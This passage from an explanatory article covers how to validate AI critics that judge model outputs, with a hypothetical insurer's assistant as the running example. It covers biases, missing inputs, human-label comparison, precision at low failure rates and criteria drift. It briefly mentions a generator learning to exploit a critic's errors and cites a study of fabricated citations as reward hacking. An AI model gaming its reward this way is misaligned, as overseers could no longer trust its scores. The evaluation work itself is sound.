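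Quotes are more useful for letting a person check a verdict quickly. Software can confirm that the quoted words are in the output, but not that they justify the verdict. Quotes also can't show that something is absent. A critic can quote the promise when it rejects a reply because it promises cover, but it has nothing to quote when it overlooks a promise.

*CXBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in regulated customer service, uses a similar format to check for problems such as unsupported promises about outcomes. Its critic, GPT-5.6 Sol, returns a pass or fail for each rule, along with the evidence and a reference to the event in the agent's log. An agent that fails any rule fails the critic's part of the assessment.

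The insurer could also delete the quoted sentence and run the critic again. If the critic still fails the reply for promising cover, either the reply contains another promise or the critic failed it for some other reason.

### What never reaches the critic

A critic can't apply a criterion to information it doesn't receive. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined software that prepared records of AI agents' work for critics. An agent acts through tool calls, structured commands to other software, such as a request to look up a booking. The preparation software copied the agents' messages but dropped every tool call. In 53 of the 60 steps under review, the agent had written no message, so the critic saw a blank. Every file still matched its hash, but a match shows only that a file hasn't changed.

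Five critics judged the steps, both before and after Xia and colleagues restored the calls. The benchmark labels 30 of the steps as wrong and 30 as correct. The table shows how many steps each critic flagged as errors in both of two runs, when the record ended at the step being judged.

| Critic | Wrong steps flagged, calls missing | Wrong steps flagged, calls restored | Correct steps flagged, calls missing | Correct steps flagged, calls restored |
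|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 21 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 19 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 20 | 23 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 21 | 19 | 17 | 7 |

When what the agent had done was hidden, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged most steps, whether they were right or wrong. It therefore scored slightly better on the wrong steps alone than when it could see what the agent had done. Claude Opus 5 answered "cannot decide" at least once on every step with this information hidden, which was more sensible but didn't identify what was missing. The critics had different prompts and settings, so the table can't be used to rank the models, and the study covers only 30 records from one system.

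Xia and colleagues propose four tests of the software around the critic:

- Create a record whose only action is a tool call, and confirm that the call appears in the text for the critic.
- Break each requirement for the input on purpose, and confirm that the checking software notices.
- Make a check fail, and confirm that nothing from the failed run reaches the critic.
- Change a file after it has passed the checks, and confirm that the critic never reads it.

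The second test showed that both of the system's separately written checking programs accepted a tool result with no matching call. After Xia and colleagues added controls, the system stopped 18 of 19 planted faults before the critic's stand-in read anything. The remaining fault was a leftover script that never ran. For the insurer, the equivalent fault would be a missing policy document. Its software should not call the critic until the document is attached, and the critic should be able to answer "cannot decide".

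### Known biases

Some tendencies can affect a critic's verdicts whatever the criterion. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports those listed in Google's October 2026 guidance. The right-hand column gives tests the insurer could use to look for each one.

| Bias | Test |
|---|---|
| Prefers longer answers | Add padding and judge again |
| Reacts to the order of the options | Swap the order |
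| Gives too much weight to grammar or formatting | Rewrite the same content with and without headings |
| Favours its own or related models' outputs | Compare with people's verdicts on outputs from several models |
| Lets one quality influence the score for another (the halo effect) | Judge each criterion in a separate call |
| Misses wrong or unsafe outputs | Add known violations to the sample |

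The size and even the direction of these biases vary between models. Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, tested five critics that are now old, on a scale where zero means no bias. Formatting had the largest effect, from 0.10 to 0.76, while the effect of order was never above 0.04. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. An insurer that assumed its critic preferred longer answers, and corrected for that, could make the critic worse. If the critic's score is also used in training, the generator learns to produce whatever the critic wrongly counts as meeting a criterion.

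Google recommends judging the same output several times, comparing the critic with human experts, and running at least two different models. Repetition alone would miss some biases. In Kim and colleagues' test on summaries, Gemma-4-31B was the most repeatable critic, but reversing the scale changed many of its scores.

A second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the errors that Jev, a fast classifier, made most confidently. The three LLM critics gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors were independent.

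### Do stronger models solve the problem?

Stronger models solve part of this problem. GPT-5.4 handled most reversed scales, and the three Claude 5.5 models enforced simple checks almost identically. GPT-6.1-sol followed Pan and colleagues' rule for conflicts in all 400 judgments.

Newer or larger models don't always comply better. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna interpreted rules differently when the list was long. In Kim and colleagues' study, a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model had larger shortfalls than a 27-billion-parameter one on four of the five test sets.

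Higher-priced models from the same three companies also made the errors that Rao and Callison-Burch found. Those errors are disagreements with human labels, so some may come from raters' unwritten conventions rather than from models failing to apply the criterion.

None of these studies provides the most useful evidence, because none reversed the meaning of a criterion for a leading critic or tested the strongest models of late 2026. The critics that struggled with 57 rules were either open-weight models or cheaper models from their makers' ranges, so a top model might do much better.

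The insurer can run the missing test on its own critic. The critic would judge a few hundred old replies against "the reply promises cover" and, in separate calls, against "the reply does not promise cover". Exactly one of these is true of any reply, so if the critic gives the same answer to both, one answer is wrong, and staff would need to read that reply.

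## Measuring a critic against people and correcting its errors

Reversing a criterion can show that a critic contradicts itself, but measuring how often the critic is wrong requires people's verdicts. The insurer therefore needs a reference set, a sample of replies that claims handlers have judged, and what it can learn from the set depends on how it picks the replies.

A random sample of live replies shows what customers receive. But if the assistant promises cover in 2% of replies, 200 random replies will contain about four promises, far too few to distinguish a critic that catches 90% of them from one that catches 60%.

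A high agreement rate means little when few items in the sample are faulty. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested critics on sentence pairs, 5.5% of which people considered faulty. The critics agreed with the majority verdict of a separate group of people on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But the critics found only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while one person working alone found 47%.

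To find more bad replies without reading thousands of good ones, the insurer can sample flagged replies more heavily and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose the critic flags 670 of 10,000 replies. Handlers read 200 of the flagged replies and find 54 bad ones (27%), then read 800 of the replies that passed and find two (0.25%). Applying these rates to all 10,000 replies gives about 181 bad replies among the 670 flagged and 23 among the other 9,330, or 2.0% of the total. The critic caught about 181 of 204 bad replies, so its fail recall is roughly 89%. This recall estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two missed replies. With one miss it would be 94%, and with three it would be 84%.

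*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a system in which a program classified citations as real or fabricated and a critic could overrule it. Together they matched hand-checked labels 96% of the time, but a critic that called everything real might have done as well. The researchers therefore drew 150 citations from four groups, with extra fabricated ones, and labelled them without seeing the system's evidence. The critic was right in 43 of the 45 cases where it had overruled the program and called a citation real, and in 48 of the 60 where it had called a citation fabricated. The labels were least accurate, with only 12 of 20 correct, in a group the critic had never examined because the program had already called those citations real.

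Handlers should also judge without seeing the critic's verdict, which could sway them. The insurer must keep the replies it uses for tuning separate from those it uses for testing.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose the insurer's critic has a fail recall of 0.90 and a pass recall of 0.95, and 2% of replies are bad. Of 1,000 replies, 20 are bad and the critic flags 18 of them. It also flags 5% of the 980 good replies, which is 49. Of its 67 flags, 18 are correct, so the critic's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 27%.

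In a reference set with equal numbers of good and bad replies, the critic flags 450 of the 500 bad replies and 25 of the 500 good ones, so about 95% of its flags are correct. A team that tested only on this set would expect one false alarm in every 20 flags, but on live replies nearly three in every four flags would be false alarms.

| Share of replies that are bad | Flags per 1,000 replies | Real flags | Precision |
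|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 54 | 4.5 | 8% |
| 2% | 67 | 18 | 27% |
| 10% | 135 | 90 | 67% |
| 50% | 475 | 450 | 95% |

The balanced set is still useful for measuring the two recalls. Fail recall is measured only on bad replies and pass recall only on good ones, so the mix doesn't affect either, as long as the replies of each kind resemble live ones. Precision, the flag rate and the agreement rate all depend on the mix. As the assistant improves and bad replies become rarer, precision falls even though the critic hasn't changed.

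A precision of 27% may be acceptable. With the costs assumed earlier, the insurer refers a reply to a claims handler when the chance of a wrongful promise is between 2.6% and 50%. The chance is 27% for a flagged reply and about 0.2% for a passed one, so handlers should read the flagged replies and the insurer can send the rest. But an insurer that treated every flag as a proven violation would be wrong about 73% of them.

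### Correcting the failure rate

The same false alarms distort the insurer's estimate of how often the assistant fails. The critic flags 6.7% of replies, more than three times the true failure rate. Flags come from bad replies that the critic catches and good replies that it wrongly rejects, so

flag rate = fail recall × failure rate + (1 − pass recall) × (1 − failure rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the failure rate gives

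flag rate = (fail recall + pass recall − 1) × failure rate + (1 − pass recall)

and solving for the failure rate gives

failure rate = (flag rate + pass recall − 1) / (fail recall + pass recall − 1)

For the insurer, the formula gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, which matches the true rate of 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in the same way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. The formula corrects the failure rate in the same way that Lee and colleagues recommend correcting the pass rate.

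The answer is exact only because both recalls are exact. If the reference set had given a pass recall of 0.96, the formula would return 3.1%, and at 0.94 it would return 0.8%. An error in pass recall changes the result 49 times as much as an equal error in fail recall, because there are 49 good replies for every bad one. Lee and colleagues propose dividing the labelling between good and bad outputs to minimise uncertainty. For the insurer, that means labelling mostly good replies.

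The formula can also return impossible values. If the critic flagged only 4% of replies, the insurer's estimated failure rate would be −1.2%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. Its classifier correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. It would therefore label about 3.2% of pairs similar even if none were, so the study set the corrected rate to zero whenever the raw rate fell below that.

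Measuring the recalls once and reusing them for a different generator is a less visible danger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined this using Youden's J, which is fail recall + pass recall − 1, the denominator of the formula. J is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one critic's J was 0.53 for one model's answers but only 0.18 for another's. On mathematics questions, its J was nearly the same for both. When Fiedler reused the recalls measured on one model for the other in one of the subjects, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

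The insurer could make the same mistake if a new version of the assistant promised cover in 3% of replies instead of 2%, but wrote in a plainer style that caused fewer false alarms. If pass recall rose to 0.97 as a result, the flag rate would fall from 6.7% to 5.6%. Correcting that rate with the old recalls would give a failure rate of 0.7%, so the new version would look much safer even though it was worse. The insurer can avoid this only by having handlers label replies from both versions.

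### Combining a few human labels with many critic scores

Prediction-powered inference starts from the other end. It takes the failure rate that people found in a random sample and uses the critic's scores to adjust for luck in the draw:

estimate = people's failure rate in the sample + λ × (critic's flag rate on the unlabelled replies − critic's flag rate in the sample)

With λ = 1, this is the original method. A later version, PPI++, automatically sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

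Suppose handlers label 500 random replies and find 12 bad ones, or 2.4%. The critic flags 7.2% of the same 500 replies but only 6.7% of 10,000 others, so the sample seems to contain slightly more bad replies than usual. With λ = 1, the estimate is 2.4 + (6.7 − 7.2), or 1.9%. If the critic flags too many replies, the excess raises both flag rates and cancels out in the subtraction, so the calculation doesn't need the critic's recalls.

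But at a failure rate of 2%, λ = 1 is a bad choice because most of the critic's flags are false alarms, so a difference between two flag rates mostly reflects chance variation in false alarms. For this critic the best λ is about 0.25, which gives an estimate of 2.3%. The table compares the standard errors, which measure how far an estimate typically differs from the true value because of random sampling.

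| Method, with 500 random labels and 10,000 unlabelled replies | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.63 |
| Error-rate correction, recalls measured on the same 500 | 1.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 1.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.25 | 0.55 |

When failures are rare, two of the three methods that use the critic give less precise estimates than the labels alone. With the best method, 500 labels give an estimate only as precise as about 640 would without the critic. If half the replies were bad, the same critic would make the estimate from 500 labels as precise as one from about 1,600.

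*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes a statistics package, offers a simple check on whether a critic is worth using. The team squares the correlation between the critic's verdicts and people's. If the result is below 0.2, the team either drops the critic's scores or improves the critic and tests it again on new items. The insurer's critic scores 0.72 on a balanced set but only 0.23 on live replies, so a balanced set would make it look far more useful for this purpose than it is.

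Prediction-powered inference also needs fresh labels for each generator, but this avoids the error from reusing old recalls. In Fiedler's simulations, its confidence intervals contained the true difference between two models about as often as they should, even when the critic treated the models differently.

### MagicSchool's false alarms

False alarms came to dominate the flags from AI critics at MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 deployed critics, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as harmful content, excessive praise or wrong arithmetic. The critics run afterwards and don't block anything. Analysts read their flags to decide whether the product needs changing.

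In six months, the company's critics made 2.5 million judgments and flagged 140,000 failures. A second model examined every flag and could not confirm 94% of them. After a supplier upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy critic, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day.

The team replaced single verdicts with up to five runs for most critics, and a case now reaches the analysts' main queue only if it fails every run. The software stops at the first pass, so most cases still cost about as much as one call. The team also chose a model for each critic separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many judgments of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 on checks of structure and mathematics.

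The third change softened the rubrics. Depending on the critic, a response now failed only if the fault was unambiguous, dominated the response, or showed in the response as a whole rather than in one checklist item. The old rubric for excessive praise failed any response with three praising phrases close together, even if the response praised specific work and then corrected it. The new rubric doesn't fail a response on that count alone.

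Rohlfs and colleagues tested the old and new critics on 2,482 invented cases that covered the company's most popular products. They also wrote 570 examples of egregious failures, with 12 to 79 for each critic.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were real | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 49% |
| Egregious failures caught by the weakest critic | 73% | 100% |

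The fall in false alarms is too large to be an accident, but the precision figures are less exact than they look. The team had tuned the critics on the same 2,482 cases. It also audited the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand, so some of the increase from 24 real flags to 43 may come from the change in auditing. Stricter wording in nine rubrics for the failures that mattered most could also explain part of the increase. The team made all the changes together, so nobody can say which helped most.

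### What a synthetic set cannot show

The egregious set shows that the new critics still catch blatant failures. But people had reviewed every case in it and removed the borderline ones, where requiring all runs to agree reduces detection most. Suppose one run flags a blatant failure 99% of the time and a subtle one 70% of the time. Five independent runs would all flag the blatant failure 95% of the time and the subtle one only 17% of the time. Real runs of the same model tend to repeat each other, so the drop would be smaller, but most of it would not show up in a set of blatant cases.

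Some of the sets are also small. A critic that catches 12 failures out of 12 could have a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. Invented cases contain only the failures someone thought of, and Rohlfs and colleagues note that theirs may under-represent contested or culturally specific ones. Invented cases also can't show precision on live traffic, which will be lower than 49% if failures are rarer there than in the test set.

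MagicSchool accepted these limits because other safeguards protect pupils and a missed failure only delays a fix. Rohlfs and colleagues say that the unanimity rule would be wrong for moderation that stands between users and the model. The insurer's critic has that role, so if the insurer runs it several times on a reply, a single "fail" should be enough to send the reply to a handler.

*LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that its 14 critics were too agreeable, the opposite of MagicSchool's problem. A majority vote reduced the worst error in their results only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting an output when at least four of the 14 voted against it cut that error to 2.8%, and a statistical correction built on about 200 hours of human labelling cut it to 1.2%. A voting rule that suits one set of critics can therefore worsen the results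 of another, and an organisation needs human labels to know whether its own critics are too agreeable or too strict.

### Agreement among critics is not agreement with people

Because those labels are expensive, an organisation may want to trust its critics when several of them agree. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested whether such agreement is reliable, using 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five critics scored each answer. The figures below are average correlations between pairs of raters.

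| What they scored | Two people | Two critics | A critic and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of the language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Whether the answer met checkable requirements | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, the critics agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% and 66% as much as people agreed with each other. With checkable requirements, that figure rose to 88%. Averaging several critics moved the result toward the critics' shared judgement, which differed from the people's. The five critics, which included GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, are old, so current models might agree with people more.

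Han and Kim found a similar split with newer critics when they had a model rewrite the clauses that critics disagreed on. As a control, they had an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random, rewritten in the same way. On news summaries, only rewriting the disputed clauses clearly raised agreement among critics. But on all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly higher after the random rewrites, though each difference could be due to chance. At the least, disagreement among critics was a poor guide to which clauses needed fixing.

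When critics tend to make the same mistakes, each extra vote adds less, and a standard formula shows how quickly the value runs out. If every pair of n critics has the same correlation r between their errors, their votes are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. Nine critics with a correlation of 0.44 are worth about two, and even a thousand would be worth less than 2.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports a panel of this kind. Established methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, even with access to the correct answers.

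Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* reports more success with a method that uses past votes to estimate how reliable each critic is and which critics agree more often than their reliability predicts. The method then gives redundant votes less weight. With ten critics, accuracy rose from 82.0% with an ordinary weighted vote to 91.2% on judging relevance, and from 69.4% to 79.2% on detecting toxic text. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier result, because the tasks and panels were different and the Amazon method models relationships between critics that simpler methods leave out.

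But the Amazon method learns without human labels. It can discount a group of critics that err together when other critics disagree with them, but it can't detect an error that all the critics share. For example, all ten critics might read "you should be fine" as general information when the insurer's handlers read it as a promise.

### What if the human labels are wrong?

People mislabel outputs too, and when failures are rare, a few wrong labels can greatly distort a critic's measured performance. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are bad, and handlers catch all 20 but also wrongly mark 1% of the good ones as bad. They would record about 30 failures. A perfect critic would flag only the 20 real ones, so its measured fail recall would be 67%, and its owners could spend weeks trying to fix it unnecessarily.

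Rechecking the labels helps, but not if handlers recheck only the cases where they disagree with the critic. Any label they changed would then move closer to the critic's judgement, and mistakes they share with the critic would remain. They also need to recheck a random sample of the cases where they agree with it.

Even careful labels contain some noise, so a fairer test compares the critic with a person judged against the same noisy labels. Researchers set one annotator aside, then measure whether the critic or that annotator comes closer to the others. *LEXam* (2025), a test built from law exams, used this approach with three legal experts and 50 answers. The critic, a combination of several models, was closer than the first expert to the average of the other two on 36 answers. In the same comparison with the second and third experts, it was closer on 34 and 37 answers respectively. By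 this standard the critic could replace any one of the experts, although they disagreed considerably with one another.

A critic's agreement with people has to be measured in the same way as people's agreement with each other. Mukherjee and colleagues show that a critic's correlation on checkable requirements rises from 0.418 to 0.519 when it is compared with the average of three people instead of with individuals. The higher figure exceeds the 0.474 correlation between individuals, but only because an average is easier to match than one person. The choice of items can also bias the result. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) explains that picking items on which people disagreed lowers the measured agreement between people, and can give even a human judge an apparent advantage.

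The original version of the test requires the same people to label every item, which few organisations can arrange. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their software draws three human verdicts on each item and measures agreement, then replaces one verdict with the critic's and measures it again. It repeats this on many resamples of the items. The critic passes if, in at least 95% of the repeats,

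agreement with the critic + 0.1 × (1 − agreement between people) > agreement between people

The middle term allows the critic to increase disagreement by up to a tenth. On one set of summaries, agreement between people was 0.60, so disagreement was 0.40 and the allowance was 0.04. Gemini-3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.65 and passed. GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54, and this drop of 0.06 exceeded the allowance.

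Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the prompting method that worked best for each model. Results depended heavily on the task, with every model passing on one set of texts and none passing on four others.

One dataset of images had correct answers as well as human labels, so Omar and colleagues could use it to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Noisy human labels can therefore still separate good critics from bad ones, provided people agree with each other enough. When agreement between people is below 0.1, even random answers can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

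A critic can also pass because it shares people's mistakes, or because it follows the majority when a minority of experts is right. Passing shows only that the critic is about as good as one typical annotator. In the study of sentence pairs, the best critic was about as good as one person at finding faults, but not as good as three.

Some outputs have no single correct label, which makes the objection harder to answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that a rater may consider several ratings reasonable, while most validation forces people to choose one. If handlers could accept either verdict on a reply, the insurer shouldn't count the critic's choice as an error. It could let handlers mark such replies as undecided and then exclude them when calculating the recalls, as long as it reports how many there are.

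### How many labels are enough

The number of labels needed depends on what the organisation wants to know. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a critic that was truly better than the human annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. On real data, models that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 110 to pass. Each item needs at least three human verdicts, so 100 items require at least 300 labels.

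*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition when correcting an average score, and does not calculate a corrected result with fewer than 15. Thirty labels may be enough for a quality such as tone, where scores vary a lot. They are far too few for the ban on promising cover, because 30 random replies would contain no such promise 55% of the time.

| What the insurer wants to know | Labels needed |
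|---|---|
| Whether the critic can stand in for one annotator | About 100 replies, three verdicts each |
| The average score on a quality that varies a lot | At least 30 random replies per version |
| A fail recall of 90%, to within 5 points | About 140 bad replies |
| A pass recall of 95%, to within 1 point | About 1,800 good replies |

The last two rows follow from the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends collecting more labels for the kinds of output where the critic predicts people's ratings poorly. If the insurer's critic judges replies about burst pipes well but replies about storm damage badly, handlers should read more of the storm replies. The analysis must then account for the different sampling rates.

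Finding the 140 bad replies takes the most work. Handlers would have to read about 7,000 random replies, since only one in 50 is bad. Reading flagged replies would be much quicker, because more than one in four is bad, but it would turn up only the failures that the critic already catches. The failures it misses are among the replies it passed, about one in 470 of which is bad.

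## How people's criteria change as they grade

A claims handler may start with a clear idea of a good reply and revise it after reading fifty. Even thousands of labels are of little use if the handler judges the last reply by a different standard from the first. Shankar and colleagues observed this criteria drift in people trying out EvalGen, their tool for writing and testing checks on a model's outputs.

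### How EvalGen turns grades into checks

EvalGen uses GPT-4 to propose criteria in plain language, based on the generator's prompt. The user can edit or delete these criteria, add new ones, and decide whether ordinary code or an AI critic should check each one. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, and EvalGen runs them all on the generator's outputs.

Meanwhile, the user grades outputs with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. EvalGen treats an output as more suspect if it fails checks that most outputs pass, and it alternates between the most and least suspect outputs so that the user sees both good and bad ones. A thumbs-up means that the output meets every criterion, so any check that fails it loses ground. EvalGen scores the checks by their coverage, which is the fail recall of the whole set, and their false failure rate, which is 1 minus the set's pass recall. It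 combines the two into one number:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

For each criterion, it keeps the candidate check with the highest alignment among those whose false failure rate is within a set limit. An output fails if it fails any check, so adding a check never lowers the share of bad outputs caught or the share of good outputs rejected, and a long list of checks tends to raise both.

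Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses both criteria and checks without asking the user. GPT-3.5 wrote 84 summaries of doctor-patient conversations and 100 product descriptions. Two of the researchers graded every output.

| | Checks | Coverage | False failure rate | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical summaries, EvalGen | 3 | 33% | 10% | 48% |
| Medical summaries, SPADE | 5 | 33% | 10% | 48% |
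| Product descriptions, EvalGen | 4 | 73% | 39% | 66% |
| Product descriptions, SPADE | 9 | 49% | 39% | 54% |

EvalGen did at least as well as SPADE with fewer checks, and it used only 16 grades per task, while SPADE had all the grades. But the researchers who did the grading also chose EvalGen's criteria, so you would expect its checks to suit their grades. Neither tool was reliable. Both missed two-thirds of the bad medical summaries and rejected 39% of the good product descriptions. The models are old, and newer ones would probably write better checks.

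### Nine practitioners change their minds

Nine people with experience building products on language models then used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. In their task, a model had to pick out up to three well-known names from a tweet and describe each in a sentence.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant started to wonder whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable if the model had removed the "#".

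Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. Another twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A consistency check would not have revealed that the grades no longer matched that person's opinion.

The two participants who graded some outputs before choosing criteria found this useful, and one who hadn't done so wished EvalGen had required it. When asked whether the final checks matched their grades, participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria.

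People's criteria may change less easily elsewhere than they did in this study. Most participants worked on a task that wasn't their own, with criteria that GPT-4 had proposed minutes before. People probably give up such criteria more readily than standards their profession has used for years.

### Can anyone fix the criteria first?

Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22, which leads to a strong conclusion:

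1. People need criteria to grade outputs.
2. Grading outputs changes people's criteria.
3. Therefore nobody can completely fix the criteria before seeing outputs.

People can grade without being able to state their criteria. In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues had six people review 50 outputs from a chatbot that collects patients' details. The participants easily spotted poor outputs but struggled to explain what was wrong. One objected to the phrase "it sucks" but could say only that outputs shouldn't be like that. A team can therefore partly avoid the catch-22 by grading on overall impression first and writing the criteria afterwards.

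But unstated criteria may differ from person to person. One of the six wanted the chatbot to skip expressions of sympathy, while two others counted them as a strength. A team needs to write its criteria down before it can expect several graders, or a critic, to apply the same ones.

Later studies support the claim that grading changes criteria. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), 12 practitioners refining an AI critic's scores discovered criteria gradually as they read. In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024), one of eight practitioners struggled because the tool asked for criteria before showing any outputs. The eight practitioners also cared mostly about accuracy early in a project and turned to style later, a change unrelated to grading.

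The most detailed follow-up is *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024). Five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services each wrote criteria for three requests, then read three AI answers to each request and revised their lists. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before reading the answers, but added an average of 4.2 each afterwards.

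These numbers may exaggerate the effect, because participants were asked to refine or add criteria after reading. None of the studies had a comparison group that revised its criteria after a pause without seeing outputs, so some of the changes may come simply from having a second try.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the word "completely", because some criteria can be set in advance. The dietitians had set minimum amounts of protein and limits on added sugar before they saw any answers. The insurer can likewise ban promises of cover before the assistant writes anything, but it can't list in advance every sentence that a customer might take as a promise. The studies support the weaker claim that a first list will usually be incomplete much better than they support the claim that fixing criteria in advance is impossible.

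### Discovering a preference or changing it

One objection is that people's preferences stay the same and people only find out how to express them. One dietitian added a criterion against the paleo diet and carb cycling after an AI answer recommended them. The dietitian surely disapproved of both already and hadn't thought to mention them. The EvalGen participant who gave bad grades to acceptable outputs also fits this account, since that person's opinion conflicted with the rule.

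Other changes fit it less well. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, people's new criteria often described something the answers already did. After one answer opened by calling a cereal a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should say "right away" whether a product is ideal. The researchers ask whether such criteria reflect real drift or overfitting, which in machine learning means fitting a few examples so closely that the result doesn't carry over to new ones. The dietitian may have found a good general rule, or may just have liked that answer.

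The insurer could distinguish between the two accounts by giving two groups of handlers the same rubric but different replies, letting each group revise the rubric, and then having both grade a third set of replies. The groups should reach similar verdicts if the handlers were uncovering a preference they already shared, but their verdicts should differ according to what each group had read if the criteria depended on the replies. None of the studies above ran this experiment.

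The best evidence for stable preferences comes from Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. They had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and repeated one idea without saying so. The repeated idea's overall ratings in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.59. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. The importance the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity didn't change significantly.

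Despite the paper's title, this looks more like noise around stable priorities than like drift. One researcher's rating would have to change by more than 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise. But the researchers rated a fixed list of eight qualities, so the study couldn't detect the addition of new criteria, which is one of the two kinds of change seen with EvalGen.

Both accounts imply that the first rubric is incomplete, but how far to trust the latest one depends on which account is right. If people are discovering a stable preference, each version should be better than the last. If their criteria adapt to the outputs, the latest version may suit only the latest outputs, so the insurer should also test it on older replies before adopting it.

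### Trained raters and settled guidelines

Another objection is that the participants in these studies were improvising, and that trained raters with settled guidelines would drift less. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar et al., 2026) tested 25 annotators who had both training and fixed definitions. They looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch.

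On average, the annotators kept only 65% of their original technique labels. They kept 74.5% of the labels for flattery, which is easy to point to in a text, but 40.8% of those for "liking", which is vaguer. The psychologists and communication experts agreed with their own earlier labels more than the teachers, parents and adolescents did. Training and written definitions therefore don't prevent change, though expertise and concrete criteria seem to reduce it.

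A grader can change a label without changing their standard. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked phrases they found annoying in research papers, with 80 hidden repeats each. One gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, showing no sign of becoming stricter or more lenient. On one group of papers, the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days, but it was steady within each batch.

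Settling guidelines usually involves reading examples. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), three annotators looked for arguments with an unstated part, and the researchers revised the guidelines between sets of examples. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.018 on the first set to 0.454 on the third. The improvement came partly from limiting what the annotators had to label, so practice wasn't the only cause.

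So the objection is right about what happens after the guidelines settle, but people still need to look at outputs first. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, and compare them to law, which courts keep refining as new cases arrive. But precedent also makes most later cases routine, which supports the objection. At the insurer, most disputes about what counts as a promise should arise early, and again when a new version of the assistant writes differently.

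### A reviewer relaxes a standard

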